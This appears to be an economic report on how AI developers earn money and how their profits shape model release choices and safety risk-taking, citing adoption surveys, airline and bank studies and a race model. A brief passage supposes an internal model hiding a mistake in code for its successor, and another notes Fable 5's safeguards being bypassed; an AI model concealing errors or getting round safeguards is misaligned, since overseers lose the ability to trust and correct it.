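| Computing cost | Data used | Developer's profit | Each firm's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
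| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 260 | 108 | 97 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 606 | 126 | 107 | 159 |

At a computing cost of 10, fine-tuning is so expensive that firms do little of it, so a lower fine-tuning fee saves them little. But the lower fee gives each firm a reason to use more data to get ahead of the other. Since both do this, neither gets ahead and both spend more. The developer may also raise the usage fee as the products improve. In this example the usage fee rises by less than half a per cent between the first two rows, so most of the firms' loss comes from their race to improve quality. By the last row, they use so much data that the savings on fine-tuning outweigh the extra spending.

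Competition helped customers in the earlier example of firms A and B, where product quality was fixed, but it can hurt them when firms can change quality. If customers become quicker to switch to the cheaper product while computing and data preparation cost little, firms gain less from improving quality and cut back on data. The drop in quality then hurts customers more than the lower price helps them.

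The developer is guaranteed to gain only because it has no rival the firms could switch to. The two firms are also identical, so neither has private data that the other lacks. The result therefore fits industries where firms have similar data better than it fits a firm like Bridgewater.

### What adopters report

The share of American businesses using AI is still modest but growing quickly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026. By early October it had reached 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey. For firms with at least 250 employees, Willison calculates a recent average of 40.7 per cent in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). These numbers can't be compared with those from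 before November 2025, because the Census Bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they count different things. A survey that counts every firm equally gives great weight to tiny businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work.

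*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only about an hour and a half a week. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

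This fits the argument that firms gain little until they reorganise, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most of them had barely used AI. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest and looks back over three years, so it covers little of the period when agents became capable of long tasks.

The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a later Goldman Sachs survey of small American firms, conducted in August, in which 86 per cent of firms used AI. Only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, but 93 per cent reported a positive effect on their business. All the firms had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may be more enthusiastic about AI than most.

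PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found more mixed results, with about 44 per cent of small businesses calling AI's financial effect positive and 27 per cent reporting no effect. Firms that often used AI were more likely to have grown, but this may be because growing firms have more money and more reason to try it.

Frequent AI users among these businesses told PYMNTS that they saved an estimated 16 per cent of revenue by using AI instead of paying for outside help, but lost an estimated 7 per cent because their own customers used AI instead of paying them. Such savings are often sales lost by other firms, so adding them up would exaggerate how much business as a whole has gained.

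### Productivity and labour's share

Any large-scale gains for adopters or their customers should eventually appear in national productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It had risen by 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, when fewer firms used AI. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947.

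These figures neither prove nor rule out a modest effect of AI. The executives' forecast of 1.4 per cent over three years amounts to less than half a percentage point a year, while annual growth rose by 1.2 points between 2023 and 2024. Productivity also depends on investment, management and how fully firms use their equipment, and the bureau doesn't separate out AI's contribution. The figures may also miss some gains to customers, because a price index that overlooks better quality understates what buyers get, as with CT scanners.

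Workers' pay and benefits fell to 53.0 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure covering the whole economy, their share was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent of that income, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic.

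The decline in the US labour share of national income began long before generative AI. One broad measure peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970. Another started to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Part of the fall comes from how statisticians count income, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their earnings as business profits.

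AI may still have contributed to the recent drop. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that it could be lowering labour's share by taking over tasks highly paid people used to do, even if total employment and productivity have barely changed. Adopters would then pay less for the same work.

But AI can also reduce workers' share of income without helping adopters. Suppose a country's income is $100, of which workers receive $54. If chip companies earn $2 more in profit and nobody's pay changes, their share falls from 54 per cent to 52.9 per cent (54 ÷ 102). Something like this has probably happened in the United States. Technology companies now earn about 30 per cent of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic, and they employ relatively few people. So we can't tell from record corporate profits whether the businesses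 that use AI are keeping its benefits.

There is also no clear sign yet that people are receiving those benefits as customers. If competition led companies to pass on large savings, lower prices would make people's pay go further. Hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices rose by 1.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as productivity. But prices depend on much besides AI, and real pay might have risen even less without AI.

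## How profit prospects shape the way developers release models

A developer with a new frontier model can sell access to everyone, publish the weights, restrict access to chosen customers, keep the model for internal use, or use it to compete with its own customers. The less it can earn by selling access, the more attractive the alternatives become. Its choice also determines who outside the company can examine the model and who can misuse it.

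### Selling access to everyone

Selling a model widely is most profitable when it is useful in many industries and the developer has enough computing power to serve them. The developer doesn't have to know which uses are most valuable, because its customers find them, and it can learn from what those customers do. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of tokens from Anthropic or $14,000 worth from OpenAI, and argues that the companies offer these discounts partly to collect data on real use.

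Some customers also test the models they buy for weaknesses. Anthropic put its Fable 5 model on general sale on 9 June 2026. Within days, somebody found a way round its safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic temporarily switched the model off for everybody, which it could do because customers had never received the weights. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, appears to have reported the flaw. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

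### Publishing the weights

Giving a model away makes sense for a company that earns its money from something else, especially if cheap models make that product more valuable. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, supports open-weight models for this reason. Giving a model away can also make sense for a developer whose model isn't good enough to sell for a high price.

Meta used to be the leading American example. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. Even so, the licence protected Meta against its largest rivals. Under the Llama 2 licence of July 2023, most businesses could use the model for free, but a company that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The licence also banned using Llama's output to improve competing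 language models. Meta relaxed that ban a year later but kept the user limit.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta introduced the first of its Muse models without publishing the weights. Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold them. It was spending enormous sums to catch up with the leading developers, and if it ever wanted to charge for a model, a free copy would compete with the paid one. Peterson notes that other developers' open-weight releases aren't guaranteed to continue either, especially if those developers get closer to the frontier.

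Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders learn more about it than any other way of releasing it. Anyone can run the model, study its internal workings and adapt it. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the publisher can neither monitor what they do nor recall the model if it proves dangerous.

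### Choosing the customers

A developer can sometimes earn more by selling to one firm than to all of them. Take the earlier example of firms A and B, where AI cuts the cost of a unit by $10. A firm makes $1,361 if only it has the model, $694 if only its rival does, and $1,000 if both do. If the developer sells to both, neither will pay more than $306, the profit it would lose by going without, so the developer collects at most $612. If the developer instead offers the model exclusively to the higher bidder, each firm will bid up to $667, because losing the auction means earning $694 instead of $1,361.

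Exclusivity therefore brings in an extra $55. If AI cut costs by $20 a unit, it would bring in about $222 extra, so the developer has a stronger reason to restrict a more capable model. Customers would lose out because prices fall less when only one firm has the model.

The calculation assumes that no other developer sells a comparable model, and it applies only to firms that compete with one another. A hospital, for example, has no reason to pay extra to keep an airline from using a model. A general-purpose model has so many unrelated uses that a developer would usually lose more by refusing customers than it would gain from exclusivity.

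A developer may refuse to supply a customer that has become a competitor. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and withhold its future models. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service, because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken an earlier contract and Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, xAI had violated them by using OpenAI's models to generate training data.

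The refusal would have cost OpenAI little. Cursor's chief executive said about 5 per cent of its users' traffic went to OpenAI. Cursor's annualised revenue was roughly $4 billion, so even if OpenAI had received 5 per cent of that, it would have given up about $200 million a year, a tiny part of its sales.

Pulling OpenAI's models from Cursor would also have done little to keep frontier AI from SpaceX, since Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity for its Claude models (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Anthropic had itself cut off competitors before. It restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly thinking of buying Windsurf, and revoked OpenAI's own access two months later. When one developer refuses a customer and another steps in, the refusal protects the first developer's models from copying but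 hardly reduces the danger to the public.

OpenAI then changed its mind. It let the November deadline pass and on 2 December announced a new agreement that gives Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Those protections may have satisfied OpenAI, but it was also well short of its sales targets, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that it wanted more revenue before its stock market listing. The companies haven't published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI still gave its original worry.

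### Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to search their own systems for weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised these organisations up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each if shared equally.

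In June Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, available only to vetted organisations, and Fable 5, which anyone could buy. Fable 5 has filters that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set these filters so cautiously that they would catch some legitimate work. Quartz (2026) reports that more than 95 per cent of sessions never trigger a filter.

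Safety concerns, scarce computing power and the prospect of higher prices could each have led Anthropic to start with a few customers. The table compares what it did with what we would expect from each motive.

| What Anthropic did | Safety | Scarce computing | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered early users up to $100 million of free use | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits only as a free trial |
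| Charged 60% less at the general release | No bearing | Fits if capacity had grown | Fits, since eager buyers had paid first |
| Charged about the same for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Filtered Fable's answers by subject | Fits | Fits poorly | Would fit if Mythos cost more |
| Required vetting for advanced cyber work on cheaper models | Fits | Fits poorly | No bearing |

The April price was five times that of Claude Opus, and Nishball and colleagues thought Anthropic earned a higher margin on the model. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that such a large model might have cost about five times as much to run on the hardware then available, and that the cost might fall to twice that of Opus by the end of 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at exactly twice the price of Opus in June. Either better hardware or a more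 efficient model arrived earlier than the post expected, or the April price had included a premium.

A shortage of computing power could credibly explain the delay before general sale. Anthropic was suffering frequent outages that April, and The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* mentions a theory that large new computing deals made the June release possible. But a shortage can't explain the filters, because passing fewer than one session in twenty to a smaller model saves little computing.

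The price motive also can't explain the vetting on cheaper models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which anyone can buy for other work. This is good evidence that Anthropic was restricting a dangerous skill. The price motive looks even weaker for the later releases. *Behold Mythos!* lists the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs only $8 and $40.

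Some of the filters also protect Anthropic from competition. Fable blocks attempts to collect its answers in order to copy its abilities. Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping to build frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It argued that it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It then abandoned the secrecy and now tells users when Fable passes such requests to Opus. According to Stratechery, Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, which also happen to be very good for its business. If so, Anthropic may have had more than one motive for the April release, and outsiders would learn most from cases in which those motives conflict.

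Anthropic's records could settle much of this. The cost of running Mythos in April would show whether the price included a large premium, and data on unused capacity would show whether Anthropic turned customers away while it had computers to spare. The list of refused applicants would be even more useful, because a company worried about safety should turn down a rich applicant with no critical software to protect and accept a volunteer project that can't pay, while a company looking for high prices should do the opposite. Outsiders can also wait until there is a surplus of computing power and see whether Anthropic keeps vetting applicants.

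*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview, the first it had issued for a model without a commercial release. Because the release was restricted, most independent researchers couldn't check the description against the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own safety policy's deadline for explaining how the model changed its assessment of the risks.

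### Taking a share of the customer's product

Suppose a pharmaceutical company would buy $10 million of model access for a drug programme that has a 10 per cent chance of producing $10 billion in sales. A 3 per cent royalty would bring the developer $300 million if the drug succeeded, so its expected value is $30 million. If the developer ran the programme itself, as shown in the table, it would keep half of the sales as profit but pay $300 million for laboratories and trials. All figures are invented and exclude computing costs.

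| $ million | Expected income | Cost of programme | Expected gain | Result if the drug fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Take a 3% royalty | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Own the programme, 10% chance of success | 500 | 300 | 200 | −300 |
| Own the programme, 5% chance of success | 250 | 300 | −50 | −300 |

The last row shows that a gain of $200 million becomes a loss of $50 million if the developer is half as likely to succeed because it has never run a trial or dealt with drug regulators. A developer without laboratories, licences and a sales force is therefore usually better off working with a company that has them.

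Weak profits from selling access give developers more reason to use their models in their own drug programmes. If a price war halved the access fees to $5 million, owning a programme would still be worth $200 million to a developer that could run one well. A developer that can't protect its lead in models might still be able to patent a drug its model discovered.

A royalty doesn't shield the developer from price competition in the same way, because it is only another way of charging for the model. A drug company that can get an almost equally good model for $10 million in fees has no reason to pay $30 million in royalties for this one.

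Timing may give the developer a reason to accept a royalty instead of fees. Suppose the sales arrive, on average, 12 years later. A developer whose investors demand 10 per cent a year values the 3 per cent royalty at $9.6 million today, slightly less than the $10 million in fees. A small biotech company whose investors demand 15 per cent values the same royalty at only $5.6 million, so it would much rather promise the royalty than pay the fees now. A 4 per cent royalty would leave both sides better off than the fees would. The royalty then works like a loan that the company repays only if the drug succeeds. The developer would need many such deals, because even with ten programmes there is about a one-in-three chance that all of them fail.

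Since early 2026, OpenAI has discussed tying some of its revenue to its customers' results. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), predicted that licensing and payment by results would follow subscriptions as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery. *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints* reports that, on the company's podcast, she described taking a portion of a successful drug's sales. After users worried that OpenAI would claim their discoveries, its researcher Kevin Weil said the idea concerned partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

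Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, objects that finding candidate drugs isn't the bottleneck. Drugs designed with AI do better in the first safety trials but are no more likely to win approval, and trials keep getting more expensive. A drug company would therefore see the model as a useful tool and refuse to share its sales revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the same article that the company wasn't doing such deals yet but might invest in some expensive research. That would be unusual for a company with such large losses.

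Payment by results has started in simpler work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* relays a report that some of OpenAI's largest customers pay only for completed jobs, such as a customer support request handled from start to finish. Both sides can check that result almost at once, whereas checking whether a drug works takes years. This kind of contract gives the developer a reason to prevent failures that the customer would notice, because it would lose its fee, but no reason to prevent harm to others when the AI completes the job.

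Developers have also begun to take stakes in the businesses that use their models. OpenAI (2025) announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company that buys and builds ordinary service businesses, and is placing staff in those businesses, starting with accounting and IT services. According to Lamba and Hu (2025), in *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push*, OpenAI paid with a research team and other resources instead of cash. In May 2026 it set up a majority-owned company that installs AI for customers. Peterson cites reports that OpenAI promised the outside investors a minimum return of 17.5 per cent and capped their profits, so OpenAI bears much of the risk if the new company does poorly.

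Even a very successful service business would add little to what investors already expect. Peterson calculates that one as large as the consulting firm Accenture would supply about 3 per cent of the annual cash OpenAI needs in his main case.

Anthropic has moved into biotechnology. In April 2026 it bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million, and it now has teams working on enzymes and drug discovery. This gives it some of the expertise that the inexperienced developer in the table lacked. But Peterson found no drug candidate, medicine sales or royalties connected with the purchase, so for now the purchase shows only that Anthropic wants the option of earning money from medicines.

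Two of OpenAI's partnerships show why customers may keep the gains. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to design experiments, which Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 per cent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. The robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models in 2025 and built its own because it needed to keep adapting the models to its robots.

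Outsiders learn less about a model when its developer sells finished products rather than access to the model. An accounting firm's clients see their tax returns and a drug regulator examines the drug, but neither has much reason to test the model used to produce them. The developer also starts competing with its own customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in an essay that the public wouldn't tolerate a few models taking the value of whole industries. Stratechery points out that Microsoft could be one of the companies harmed.

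### Keeping a model for internal use

Some advantages are worth most when only one firm has them. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the profit case for internal use, gives the example of financial trading, where it argues that the total value of an advantage falls in proportion to the number of firms that have it. If one firm could earn $1 billion a year from an advantage, ten firms would earn $100 million in total. A developer that sold a model providing this advantage to all ten could collect at most $100 million a year, but it could earn $1 billion by keeping the model and trading with it.

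Most uses of AI are unlike trading. If a model saves each of ten hospitals $100 million regardless of whether the others use it, the developer should sell it to all ten. AI research is closer to trading, because a model that speeds up work on its successor gives its developer a bigger lead if rivals can't use it.

Internal use also takes computing capacity away from customers. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and annualised revenue of just over $20 billion, by Friar's figures, so each gigawatt supported more than $10 billion of sales. A trading business that occupied a whole gigawatt would need to earn at least that much to be worthwhile. Ten billion dollars is about 5 per cent of the trading industry's annual revenue, which the essay puts at $200 billion. Trading might need far less computing, but it would also need capital, licences and experienced traders.

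The essay's evidence that developers are already moving in this direction is thin. It consists of a rumour about one developer, some work with trading firms, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio. Internal use for research and programming is much better established and already takes up a good part of the leading developers' computing power.

Customers can't scrutinize a model that never leaves the company. When a model is sold, buyers complain about wrong answers, compare it with rivals and sometimes refuse to sign a contract until the developer fixes a problem. Outside experts also look for ways round its safeguards, as somebody did with Fable 5. If an internal model writes code for its own successor and hides a mistake, only the developer's employees can notice, and they may be under pressure to finish before a competitor does. The public may not know the model exists unless the law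 requires the developer to disclose it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the first news of Mythos came from a data leak in March, weeks before Anthropic announced it.

On the other hand, outsiders can't use an internal model to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon, and competitors can't copy it by training on its answers. For a model with dangerous skills and unreliable safeguards, these protections may matter more than the loss of outside scrutiny. Thieves could still steal the weights, and the developer's staff could still misuse the model. Complete secrecy would also leave defenders without the model's help. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, many in programs that only other organisations could fix.

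## How a developer's profits affect its willingness to take risks

A developer may skimp on testing because it earns little and needs sales to survive, or because it expects to earn a fortune and wants to do so before its rivals. Studies of airlines and banks give some support to the first concern, while the second comes mainly from mathematical models of races.

### Something to lose

Suppose a developer is considering another month of tests. The delay would cost $100 million and would lower the chance that the new model ruins the company, say through lawsuits or a government ban, by 0.1 percentage points. For a company worth $500 billion, that reduction is worth $500 million, so the delay is a bargain. For a company worth $20 billion it is worth only $20 million, and the company does better by releasing the model at once. In general, the delay pays if

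reduction in the chance of ruin × value of the company > cost of the delay.

A developer's value depends on its future profits, so it can have a lot to lose even while it is unprofitable. Investors value OpenAI at over $1 trillion despite its huge losses. But a developer that is about to miss its payments may have little to lose, because it could fail unless its next release succeeds.

The example favours the large company because it assumes that a month's delay would cost both companies the same $100 million. If the delay instead cost each company 0.02 per cent of its value, the larger one would lose $100 million and the smaller one $4 million, and both would choose to wait.

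### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines are a useful comparison because they can hardly hide an accident. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compares the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins. It uses each airline's margin from the previous year because an accident can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. It also controls for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in aviation safety.

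An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The margin of error for this estimate just includes zero, but the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. The link is therefore unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both safety and making money, though a change of management could still have affected both.

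The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the six largest. She got a similar result for incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher margins were associated with more reported incidents, though that may be because careful airlines report more of them.

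Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely. The leading AI developers can raise money, but no American agency inspects them the way the FAA inspects airlines. Airlines also have passengers, crews and insurers who can punish them for a poor safety record, whereas many victims of an AI system would have no dealings with its developer.

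A later study by Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. Perhaps managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach their target. If AI developers behave the same way, one that is slightly short of its sales target could be more dangerous than one that is far short of it.

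### Banks with little left to lose

A firm's owners can profit from a gamble that loses money on average if someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $95 million, which the government insures. If the bank invests safely, its owners keep $5 million. If it instead takes a gamble that leaves it with either $115 million or $75 million, with equal probability, it loses $5 million on average. But the owners get $20 million if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $10 million, so they prefer to gamble. If the bank fails, the government pays the $20 million that the bank can't repay its depositors.

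Now suppose the bank also expects future profits worth $30 million today, which the owners lose if it fails. Investing safely is then worth $35 million to them, and the gamble is worth $25 million (half the sum of $20 million and $30 million). They will invest safely whenever the future profits are worth more than $10 million.

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley used this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of banks' future profits, their "charter value", so the banks took more risk and held less capital. He had tested this in a 1988 working paper on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Banks that investors valued highly relative to their assets held more capital and paid lower interest on large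 deposits, a sign that lenders considered them safer.

Keeley's test can't fully separate cause from effect. Gan (2004) points out in *Banking market structure and financial stability* that a bank's market value includes the value of the government's guarantee as well as its expected profits. Some measures of risk are also misleading. Bad loans, for instance, make a bank look risky and reduce its market value even if its managers never chose to take more risk.

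Gan studied how Texas savings and loan associations, which specialise in mortgages, responded to a sudden loss of profits that they hadn't caused themselves. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and a new federal tax law made property less attractive, which ruined the associations' business. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 per cent below their 1984 level. Associations with valuable future prospects tended to become more cautious, while those with poor prospects took more risk. Gan also found that associations facing less local competition had more valuable prospects to begin with.

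This is the best evidence here that having something to lose makes a firm careful. It also suggests that a price war among AI developers might affect them differently. A leader that expected to recover might spend more on avoiding a disaster, while a struggling rival might risk its survival on its next model.

Banks have reasons besides profits to limit their risks. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) found that charter value had less influence on risk later in the period from 1986 to 2003, even though average charter values had risen. By then, banks had more of their own capital at stake, and supervisors and investors had become better at penalizing banks for taking risks.

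High profits can also make bigger risks possible. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (*Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking*, 2019) argue that a profitable bank can borrow more and so take risks on a larger scale. Something similar may apply to AI, since suppliers would be unlikely to reserve as much computing capacity for a developer with poor prospects as they have for Anthropic.

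### A race to be first

A developer might lose a great deal if a rival gets to a powerful new model first, whereas a bank rarely loses its whole business because a competitor makes a loan a month earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

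Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, nobody knows anyone's capability (including their own), and all choose the same s. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

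s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1.

The table gives the chance of a disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

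More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. The race becomes safer if capability matters more (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. But if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the danger, since the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

Information about how developers compare can also be dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. By this logic, published test scores could intensify a race, although they also help outsiders judge the models.

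Even when enmity is almost zero, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of disaster if two racing teams each know only their own capability. A team that took more precautions would lose to some weaker rivals that take even fewer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues against stopping on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the model assumes one race, one winner and no regulator, and that a team can't fix a problem after winning. Real developers release one AI model after another and learn from failures between releases.

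### If the loser shares in the gains

Enmity (e) can be purely commercial. If the winner of a race earns $100 billion and the loser earns $10 billion, losing costs a developer 90 per cent of the prize, so e = 0.9. If hardware makers and adopters then take half of both developers' profits, the winner earns $50 billion and the loser $5 billion, and e is still 0.9. Lower profits alone therefore don't reduce the relative cost of losing.

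Enmity falls only if the loser shares in what the others gain. Suppose each developer also owns businesses that would earn an extra $50 billion from good AI, whoever built it. The winner now gets $100 billion and the loser $55 billion, so enmity (e) falls to 0.45. With two teams, μ = 1, and neither team knowing its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster drops from 44 per cent to zero.

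Google is in roughly this position. If Anthropic beats it, Google still has its search business and still collects Anthropic's payments for computing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a large business to fall back on. But developers and governments also race for reasons other than money. A developer that thinks a rival will misuse AI, or a government that fears another country's army, will want to win almost as much even if cloud providers take more of the profit.

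The size of the prize can also affect how many teams enter. The model takes this number as given, but large expected profits attract companies such as Meta and xAI. If developers captured little of the value from AI, investors would probably finance fewer of them, and in most versions of the model a race with fewer teams is safer.

Developers might also agree to slow down together. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, when all of them gain from cooperating and when all of them suffer if nobody does. It also helps if a developer can't gain much by breaking the agreement or lose much when someone else breaks it. Neither of these last two conditions holds in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

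### Why the size of the prize can cancel out

A developer would lose its future profits in a disaster, so larger profits give it more reason to be cautious. But those profits may also depend on beating competitors, in which case larger profits also give it more reason to move quickly.

Let W be the prize for being first and w the developer's chance of winning it. Let K be the profits it will earn whether or not it wins, provided it isn't ruined. Skipping a test raises its chance of winning by a, and raises its chance of ruin from zero to b. Skipping pays if

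a(1 − b)W > b(K + wW).

If the prize is the developer's only source of profit, K is zero and W cancels out, leaving a(1 − b) > bw. With a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin, the developer skips the test if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than about 0.05 percentage points. That threshold is the same whether the prize is $20 billion or $500 billion.

The table shows what happens if skipping the test raises the chance of winning by one full percentage point.

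| Prize for being first | Profits kept either way | Gain from speed, $ million | Cost of extra risk, $ million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0 | 200 | 10 | Skip the test |
| $500 billion | 0 | 4,995 | 250 | Skip the test |
| $20 billion | $500 billion | 200 | 510 | Run the test |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | 4,995 | 750 | Skip the test |

So being rich doesn't necessarily make a developer careful or reckless. A developer has more reason to be cautious if its profits are safe from competitors, and more reason to hurry if only the winner will profit. The earlier example of a $100 million delay favoured the large company because waiting cost a fixed sum. When only the winner profits, a developer that waits gives up a share of the prize, which is a larger loss when the prize is larger.

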